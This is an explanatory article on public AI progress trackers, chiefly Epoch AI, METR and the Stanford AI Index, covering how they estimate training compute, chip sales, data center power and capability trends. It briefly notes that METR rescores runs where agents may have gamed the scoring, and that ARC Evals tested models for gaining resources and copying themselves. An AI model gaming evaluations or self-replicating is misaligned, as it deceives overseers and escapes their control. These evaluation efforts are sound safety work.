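# Public trackers of AI progress: how they measure compute, capabilities, costs and use, and how forecasters rely on them

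## What AI progress trackers measure and where their data come from

AI progress trackers are public projects that repeatedly measure some aspect of artificial intelligence and publish the results as a series. Some record the inputs to AI development, such as chips, electricity and money, while others record what AI systems can do or how much people use them. Three organisations maintain the best-known trackers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that started in 2021, keeps databases of AI models, chips, data centers and companies. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent safety research organisation, gives tasks to AI systems and times skilled people on the same tasks. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compiles the AI Index, an annual statistical report.

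Most of the measurements concern models. A model is a program that developers train by having computers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it handles a large body of example data well. Researchers call a model an agent when it can use tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a job of many steps by itself.

Forecasters depend on these records more than anyone. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. No accepted theory predicts how capable models will be some years from now, so forecasters usually extend a past trend, which requires a record in constant units. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Epoch AI watches data centers because their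 construction is an early and concrete sign of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing and where it may hit a limit. OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI systems.

### From raw evidence to forecast

Published figures tend to go through the same steps. Somebody gathers raw evidence, turns it into an estimate, adds the estimate to a series and charts the series. A forecaster then extends the chart into the future. The power of the world's largest AI data center is a convenient example of these steps.

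Epoch AI's analysts use satellite images and permit documents to estimate a site's IT power, which is the electrical power its computers use, excluding cooling and other overhead. They estimate about 946 megawatts (MW) for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The published series lists only sites that set a record for IT power. These include Google's Papillion site at 237 MW in August 2024, Colossus 1 at 278 MW in February 2025, and New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 398 MW in June 2025. Each row links to a source document. According to the chart's headline, the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

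That rate depends on several factors, including which sites the analysts know about. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of satellite and permit data, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. This share is called the tracker's coverage. If a site outside the database were larger than any in it, the new record would be missing from the tracker.

Trackers also choose which unit to measure in. On 5 November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates, listed Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its capacity). A day later Epoch AI's ranking by power put New Carlisle first, at 1,037 MW. Both rankings can be right, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The record in H100-equivalents has also grown faster than the record in power,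 doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's estimate.

If the ten-month doubling continues from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, the largest site will draw about 3,600 MW by May 2028. Epoch AI instead forecasts from construction progress and the timelines in permit applications, as it explained when it launched the database. By that method, the largest planned site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, reaches 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6 after eighteen months. The construction method deserves more trust over so short a span, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and a site that could surpass Fairwater by then should already be visible from above. Beyond about two years, current construction is no longer a guide, and forecasters have to extrapolate from the trend.

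### Four kinds of evidence, and who controls them

Trackers get their data from company statements, physical traces, tests they run themselves, surveys and usage logs. The most important thing about each source is who can withhold it.

Company statements include research papers, blog posts, press releases and financial reports. Trackers rely on them to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI records the developer's figure if one is published. Otherwise, it estimates the figure from the model's design and training data, or from the type of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Estimation* acknowledges that even these details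 came from secondhand reporting for OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies may be disclosing less, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts today's most capable models among the least transparent.

Physical evidence is harder for companies to withhold. A company cannot hide a data center that draws several hundred megawatts from satellites, and local authorities keep the permit files, although the company's own staff fill in the applications. This evidence does not cover what happens inside the building. A satellite image does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

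The third kind comes from testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A tracker that runs its own benchmark chooses the tasks, the scoring and the publication date, so the result depends a good deal on its judgement. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on each task, for roughly a thousand runs per model. Several human reviewers then check the runs where the agent may have gamed the scoring and rescore them if necessary. One evaluation takes at least a week or two. Because its staff is limited, METR skips some releases, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the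 abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Even trackers that run their own tests must wait for developers to give outsiders access to a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Because trackers depend on developers for access, they use definitions of "frontier" that they can check from outside. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out, so a more capable model trained with less compute can miss the list, and a model unknown outside its developer cannot be on it.

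Surveys and usage logs make up the fourth kind of data. Whoever runs a survey writes the questions and owns the answers. Epoch AI, for example, has published two waves of polling on AI use, from March and July 2026. Usage logs are held on the developer's own servers. OpenAI used internal records to make two estimates that nobody outside the company can recompute: the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices.

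Outside evaluators occasionally get to see a company's internal evidence. METR spent eleven weeks examining how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model judged that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Meanwhile, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, on the company's own capability index (the AECI), were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Treating the productivity estimate as the speed of progress would therefore overstate it about sixfold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence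 the evaluators had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public can see only part of the evidence behind them.

Trackers also reuse one another's data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's dataset for its account of notable models and cautions that the dataset is hand-picked and does not include every model. Because the two share data, their agreement on a trend in training compute is not independent confirmation.

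### Errors, axes and doubling times

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 90% or 95%. For example, METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI uses a set of rules to sort its records of training compute into three classes, each representing a 90% interval. A "Confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one, such as GPT-4's, within a factor of about 30.

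These factors are easier to judge when converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months, and a factor of 30 a little over two years. A speculative estimate could therefore place a model two years too early or too late on the trend. The growth rate is much more certain, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year according to Epoch AI, because errors in individual records partly cancel when there are many of them. But they cancel only if they are unrelated to the date. If companies disclose less each year and estimates for recent models tend to be too high or too low, the estimated growth rate will be biased in the same direction.

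Charts of such data normally have a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, for example from 10 to 100 to 1,000, instead of adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate. However, large errors look small. On an axis that runs from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a threefold error takes up about an eighth of the height.

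The usual summary of a straight line on such a chart is its doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. To convert a doubling time of *d* days into growth over a year, one counts how many doublings fit into the year and raises 2 to that number:

yearly growth factor = 2^(365/*d*)

A doubling time can be converted to annual growth, as with METR's time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. When METR revised it in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). A year contains 365/131 ≈ 2.79 such periods, so the time horizon grows by a factor of about 2^2.79 ≈ 6.9 a year. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, which gives a factor of about 3.6 a year. Over two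 years, the faster rate gives growth by a factor of about 48 and the slower one about 13.

Forecasters use the same relation in reverse to estimate when a quantity will reach a target. The time needed is *d* × log2(target ÷ current value), where *d* is the doubling time and the logarithm gives the number of doublings. A tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings, or 435 days at the faster pace and 651 at the slower. The choice of starting year for the trend line therefore moves the forecast date by about seven months, even when forecasters agree on the target.

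The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, has an arbitrary zero, so it has no doubling time. Epoch AI instead reports its growth in points, 14 a year since September 2024. According to Globaia, which republishes the ECI as a chart, Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds new models and benchmarks, and this can shift past scores by a few points. Globaia charted a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis until November 2026, but stopped when version 5 re-scored only the newest models, which broke the series going back to 2023.

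### The main trackers

The table lists the trackers that come up most often in the debate about AI timelines, plus two smaller series based on surveys and usage logs.

| Tracker | Run by | What it measures | Main evidence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Epoch AI | Training compute, size, cost and hardware of over 3,200 systems since 1950 | Company statements | Running database |
| AI Data Centers | Epoch AI | Power, computing capacity and construction dates of large sites | Physical traces | Running database; latest update 23 November 2026 |
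| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | One capability score per model | Test results from many benchmarks | New fit as models and benchmarks come in |
| Time horizons | METR | Length of task that agents can finish | Own tests | Irregular, as results for new models are ready |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | One capability score per model | Own tests | Numbered versions; version 5 by November 2026 |
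| AI Index | Stanford HAI | Research, technical performance, economy, policy, public opinion | Compilation, including Epoch AI's data | Yearly; ninth edition April 2026 |
| Polling on AI Usage | Epoch AI | Who uses AI, and how | Surveys | Waves in March and July 2026 |
| Research acceleration reports | OpenAI | Use and success of agents in OpenAI's own research | Usage logs and a staff survey | First in September 2026; second with data to October |

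## From the first progress charts to the annual AI Index, 2016 to 2026

None of the trackers in the table above had published a figure before 2017. To see how fast AI was improving, people had to find lists that individual researchers and hobby groups kept, usually for one task each. Rodrigo Benenson collected results in computer vision, Gabriel Synnaeve did the same for speech recognition, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association kept a record of chess programs' strength over time. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered more fields, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage kept a general collection of progress measurements.

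Grace also co-founded AI Impacts, a small research project begun in the mid-2010s. It gathered historical evidence on questions such as how fast computing had become cheaper. In 2016 it helped survey several hundred machine learning researchers on when they expected AI to outperform people, and it repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. A survey suits a small group because it needs work only when a new wave goes out, whereas a table of the best results needs attention every week.

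### Notebooks and leaderboards

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in the United States, tried to merge the scattered lists into one. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions, and it found no good single place to look up the best results. Eckersley announced a pilot on 20 June 2017 in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* and asked machine learning researchers to contribute.

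*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) was a notebook, a web page that combines text, charts and the code that draws them. It divided AI into problems such as image recognition, translation and reading comprehension. Each problem had one or more metrics, usually test datasets, and each metric had measurements, which were the dated scores of individual systems. Eight earlier collections, including those of Benenson, Synnaeve, Grace, and Clark and Brundage, supplied much of the data.

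The rest took manual work. Eckersley and Nasser copied tables of Atari video game scores from research papers into a file, then processed it with a script. They used another script to copy vision results from Benenson's site and corrected the output by hand. The notebook's log of one such import lists 34 results as skipped. The pair started the notebook in 2017 with support from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, but nobody has updated it since that year. It covered more than a dozen subfields, each with its own papers to read, and outside contributors did not take over the work.

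Two of the notebook's entries point to problems that later trackers also had. One was the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. Eckersley and Nasser considered it a poor measure of progress because its questions changed every year, and suggested that the organisers also put each year's questions to the best entrants of earlier years. Artificial Analysis skipped a similar step in 2026, which caused a break in its own series. The other entry, listed as unsolved, was a single system that could solve every problem the notebook counted as solved. A separate chart for each task suited the specialised programs of 2017, but is an awkward way to follow one model that translates, writes code and answers exam questions.

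Papers with Code, a website that started in 2018, got around the shortage of labour for some years by letting users add entries themselves. It linked research papers to their code and ranked their results on leaderboards. Facebook, now Meta, took it over in 2019. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks, according to the online course provider Coursera. The site shut down in July 2025, although its data remain public. Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described it as unmaintained after the takeover. He has been rebuilding it with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards, but he checks the results himself, so the new version again depends on one person's time.

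### Estimates and institutes

The first AI Index came out in the same year as EFF's notebook and covered more than test scores. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), it included measures of the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital investment, measures of technical performance, such as how well computers understood images, and derivative measures, which related one trend to another. The project grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) listed the steering committee as Yoav Shoham, Raymond Perrault, Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. All four are still on the committee for the 2026 edition, and Clark is now at Anthropic. The Index probably lasted partly because it had a yearly deadline, a university home and data from organisations that collect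 it for their own purposes.

EFF and the AI Index mostly gathered numbers that were already published. Developers seldom reported how much compute they used for training, so OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in May 2018, estimated it for well-known models. Like Epoch AI today, they worked from either the model's design or the chips used and the length of the training run. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold.

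In 2019 OpenAI added an analysis of the years before 2012, but it did not keep updating the chart. Epoch AI took on roughly that work. It began in 2021, when Jaime Sevilla and other researchers were building a shared table of model sizes and training compute, and it launched as an organisation in 2022. That year it published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered more than a hundred models and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

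A forecaster who assumes that training compute doubles every 3.4 months would expect it to grow about 200,000-fold in five years, while one who assumes a doubling time of six months would expect about 1,000-fold growth. OpenAI based its trend on a small number of record-setting runs that ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used an unusually large amount of compute for 2017. Epoch AI's trend covered more models and more years, so it was less sensitive to any one of them.

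METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a safety-testing team that Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release to see whether the models could gain resources and copy themselves to other computers. These tests assessed the danger of individual models and did not track a trend. The team became independent and took the name METR in December 2023. Its well-known series began only in 2025, when it started to publish time horizons.

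Trackers also moved from single benchmarks to combined scores. As the best models approached full marks on one test after another, the charts went flat, and Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis began to merge many tests into one score per model. A combined score lets a series continue after any one test stops being useful, but readers can't check it against a published paper, as they could with an entry in EFF's notebook. Unlike most of the older projects, the newer ones have paid staff whose main job is to keep the data current.

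### Where the 2026 AI Index gets its numbers

The AI Index is the only one of the 2017 projects that still publishes, and it now runs to more than 400 pages. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, Lightcast, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey. The Index's staff collect some series themselves, mostly about research.

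The AI Index team identifies AI publications in OpenAlex, an open database of over 260 million works, using software that compares titles and abstracts with a list of 2,369 AI topics. The team finds AI patents in a European Patent Office database by keyword and classification code, and asks conference organisers for attendance totals. For the medicine chapter, it searches PubMed, an index of medical papers. One of the searches accepts any paper with "AI" in its title or abstract, but in medicine "AI" can also stand for aromatase inhibitors, a class of breast cancer drugs.

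The carbon emissions of training are also the Index's own estimates. The staff enter the type of chip, the hours of use and the location into a published calculator. The hours come from Epoch AI or the developer's technical paper, and the location is where the model's team works, which may not be where the data center is. For newer chips such as Nvidia's H100, the staff substituted the older A100. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the A100 at 400, so counting an H100 hour as an A100 hour would understate the electricity used. The headline figure for Grok 4, 72,816 tons of CO2 equivalent, is much less certain than it looks.

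For the chapter on technical performance, the staff copy benchmark scores from leaderboards, company papers, blog posts and product announcements, and assume that the scores companies report are accurate. The Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, caution in their introduction that independent testing does not always confirm developers' claims. The chapter is therefore a better guide to what companies have announced than to what an outside tester would find.

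The economy chapter depends most on commercial suppliers, and their definitions shape the results. Quid, a data analysis firm, provides the investment figures, including the $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. It searches two company databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, for firms that describe themselves with terms such as "AI" or "machine learning" and have raised more than $1.5 million over ten years. Some deals are missing because the parties did not disclose the amount. A firm can also enter the count by adding "AI" to its description without changing what it does.

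Lightcast, which analyses job advertisements from over 51,000 websites, counts a post as an AI job if the text mentions any of more than 300 skills. The list includes Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and "Interactive Kiosk". For the 2026 edition, Lightcast added 24 skills and a new group for AI agents. If it applied the longer list only to new advertisements, part of any measured growth in AI jobs would come from the added skills.

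Zeki tracks 658,000 AI specialists outside China through public career records. These records appear to be the basis for another headline finding, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. People often update their profiles late, and when a record has a gap, Zeki assumes the person still lives in the last known country. Someone who moved in 2025 but has not said so online is therefore counted in the old country, while earlier moves have had years to show up. The fall in the latest year is probably smaller than 80%, though late updates alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

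The Index draws on two databases of incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses an automated system that scans news in several languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The OECD system's six-month average is 326 incidents a month, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes the human-edited records as better in quality but slower to appear and tilted towards English-language media and prominent cases. Both databases depend on what people report, so an increase can reflect more harm, more journalists writing about AI, or both.

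### Notable models and a revision after release

The Index's count of "notable" AI models by country uses Epoch AI's hand-picked dataset. A model qualifies if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or has many citations. A model belongs to a country if the paper that introduced it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts once for each. Epoch AI selects its frontier models differently, by training compute. The Index's summary attributes over 90% of "notable frontier models" to industry, but the chapter's figure is for notable models in general.

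Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, so the Index's count depends on the day its staff copy the data. Stanford HAI published the 2026 edition on 13 April. The first version of its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) used a copy from 12 February, and a later version used one from 22 April.

| Notable models released in 2025 | Data of 12 February 2026 | Data of 22 April 2026 |
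|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| All models | 95 | 102 |

In ten weeks the US count grew by nine models, but the whole list grew by only seven. Some of the increase must therefore come from changes to models already on the list, most likely to the countries Epoch AI assigned them. The US lead over China widened from 20 models to 24, although neither country released anything new in 2025.

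The revision even reversed the trend. In the first version, the chart of models by type of access showed 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The revised chart shows 98 and 102, but the editors kept their statement that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. According to the Index, totals in this chart may differ slightly from those elsewhere, but the Index's count by sector also comes to 102 for 2025. The most recent year in a database of this kind is usually the least complete, so a small fall at the end of the series is weak evidence of a slowdown.

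Another headline figure changed by much more. In the first version, the water that GPT-4o uses in a year to answer users "may exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people". The figure is 1.2 million in the revised version, so quotations from the first version are too high by a factor of ten.

### How old the figures are

A yearly report combines data of very different ages. The 2026 edition also uses opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and a study of Hugging Face downloads by Longpre and colleagues. The study covers only the 200 most popular models each week, which account for about half of all downloads.

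| Subject | Source | Latest data | Age at release on 13 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Epoch AI | 12 February 2026 | 2 months |
| Private investment | Quid | 31 December 2025 | 3½ months |
| Model downloads | Longpre and colleagues | August 2025 | 7½ months |
| Use of AI by businesses | McKinsey | 29 July 2025 | 8½ months |
| Trust in governments to regulate AI | Pew | Spring 2025 | About a year |
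| Most-cited papers, by country | The Index's own count | Papers from 2024 | Over 15 months |

A delay of a year does little harm to a series that changes slowly, such as the geography of highly cited research, but it matters more for business adoption of AI. Gil and Perrault report in their introduction that "organizational adoption" has risen to 88%, and the Index repeats the figure in the first of its fifteen main findings. It comes from *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that 1,993 people in 105 countries completed online between 25 June and 29 July 2025. After McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world economic output, 88% of respondents reported that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function.

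The Index left out most of that description when it reported the figure. It is a share of survey respondents, not of the world's companies. About 38% of the respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and very few companies are that large. The weighting corrects for having too many answers from one country, but not for having too many from big firms. The threshold is also low, so a company whose marketing department regularly uses a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. The Index itself reports single-digit percentages for the use of AI agents in nearly every business function, which gives a very different impression of how far adoption has gone.

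The survey's age adds to the problem. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the length of tasks agents could finish would have grown almost fourfold between the last questionnaire and the Index's release. If the tenth edition also appears in April, the 88% figure will be more than twenty months old when a newer one replaces it.

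## Estimating training compute and counting AI chips

Many of the figures that the AI Index and forecasters take from Epoch AI are estimates. Epoch's analysts use two main methods to estimate a model's training compute, and separate ones to count the world's AI chips and assign them to owners.

### Two formulas for training compute

The first method counts arithmetic operations. A neural network consists of connections, and to process one piece of data the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each, or two operations. Researchers call this a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. Training on one piece of data therefore costs about three forward passes:

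training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Language models learn from tokens, which are short chunks of text, and have roughly one connection per parameter, so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so only the parameters in that part count.

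The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. It is usually 30 to 50% in large training runs, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data. Epoch AI often has to guess the utilization, so it prefers to count operations when it can.

The Transformer of 2017, which introduced the design behind today's language models, illustrates the first method. Its developers described every layer and trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Multiplying by three and by the number of tokens gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut with six operations per parameter gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more, because about 62 million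 of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic.

For iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, OpenAI published the chip time, roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100. Epoch AI assumes that the training used 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and that utilization was 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

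Each assumption adds error. At 50% utilization, the estimate rises to 1.35 × 10^22. OpenAI did not state the number format either. For MedBERT, which was trained on a V100 and also lacks these details, Epoch AI estimates that the missing information could change the result fourfold. If iGPT-L's true figure were four times lower, it would be 2 × 10^21. The highest and lowest estimates would then differ by a factor of 1.67 × 4, or almost seven, even though OpenAI disclosed the chip time. The low end is unlikely, because 16-bit training was a reasonable choice for a large company in 2020.

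Independent errors seldom all point the same way, so the realistic range is narrower than the product of the extremes. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI put OpenAI's cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, using 10th and 90th percentiles. The extremes are 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days, a factor of 4.6 apart. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, their widths combine like this:

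ln(combined width) = √((ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)²) ≈ 1.1

The combined range spans a factor of about 3.0. Including uncertainty in utilization, from 30 to 50%, widens it to 3.4, while multiplying all three widths gives 7.6. The true width is closer to 7.6 if the errors are related, for example if one mistaken report affected both the cluster size and the dates.

### When the developer discloses little

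Epoch AI still labels an estimate "Confident" if the only guess it needs is a typical value for utilization. If details are missing, as they are for MedBERT, the label is "Likely". When the analysts have to guess the main inputs, such as the hardware and the length of the run, the label is usually "Speculative", and such models appear with question marks on some charts, according to *Data on AI Models*. The label reflects whichever is least certain: training compute, number of parameters or training data size. A model with a well-documented training run can therefore have a low-confidence label because nobody outside the company knows how much data it used.

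A model's training hardware is often unknown. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI reports it for only 38% of the closed models on its notable list. For the rest, the analysts can sometimes infer the type of chip from the company and the year. Google, for instance, would probably have used the latest generation of its own chips at the time.

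When even less is known about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's scores, and checks the curves by leaving some results out of the fit. If Epoch knows roughly how many chips the developer had, it combines that with the estimate from the scores.

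Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can overstate it because developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the best open pretrained model of its time, DeepSeek-V3, using a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3. A curve fitted to Llama 3 would have overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute about tenfold. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Llama 3, but this method would still overstate the compute of an unusually efficient new model. Epoch AI also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are based on those scores.

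Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and identified 33 of all kinds. For image and video generators, which lack standard benchmarks, it relied on users' preferences between competing products and on the developers' computing resources. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction cannot establish whether a model is above the threshold.

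### GPT-5 and the limits of pretraining compute

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship model but probably used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, this was because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then post-train it with methods that include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards whatever succeeded.

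Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. A forecaster who expected capability to follow the size of the pretraining run would have seen the smaller GPT-5 as a step backwards.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A chart of final runs can therefore show compute falling while a company's research effort grows.

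Epoch AI's training-compute figure includes pretraining and any existing model that the developer built on, but compute for fine-tuning goes in a separate column. DataHub, which republishes the database, also lists a separate field for post-training compute. A chart of the main column may therefore show the same compute for two releases that share a pretrained base but received different amounts of reinforcement learning. Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate because it depends on how many attempts the model generated, which developers have little reason to publish.

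Training compute excludes inference, the running of a finished model. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it can score higher by using more compute per question. Two systems with the same training compute can perform very differently if one is allowed to use a hundred times as many tokens.

New data from OpenAI support the idea that post-training mattered more for some years. The company published its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, though they came out nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The comparison is imperfect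 because OpenAI measured the scores on a small amount of text and, partway through, changed how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph of these scores is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so pretraining compute may become a better guide to new models than it was for GPT-5.

### Counting chips from company accounts

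Chip sales avoid the problem of dividing compute between training and inference, because one count covers all of it. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

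Chipmakers do not consistently publish unit sales, so the number of chips is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data describes a different method for each company. The table lists these methods alongside shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that uses the same unit.

| Chip designer | How Epoch AI estimates sales | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 |
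|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue from AI computing, divided by estimated prices | 2,960,000 |
| Google | Supplier Broadcom's revenue, divided by a modelled price | 976,000 |
| AMD | Revenue, divided by estimated prices | 226,000 |
| Amazon | Mainly the company's own disclosure of chip numbers | 221,000 |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' estimates | 132,000 |

Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter but does not consistently break it down by type of chip. Epoch AI estimates the breakdown from remarks on earnings calls, then divides the revenue for each type by an average price. It estimates revenue of about $126 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the total at 4 million chips for $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China.

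Huang's figures are the best check on the method, but they also influence it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, its analysts found a software error in January 2026 that had made prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's apparent total, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it had been. The agreement on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the method works. Blackwell, the next generation, is a better test. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million chips, about 15% below Huang's 3 million.

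To count Google's chips, Epoch AI first estimates how much Google spends with Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and its managers attribute 65 to 70% of such revenue to custom AI chips. Subtracting what Meta spent leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. Epoch AI estimates a chip's price by adding up the cost of its parts and applying an estimated profit margin for Broadcom, which gives about $12,000 for a TPU v7. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

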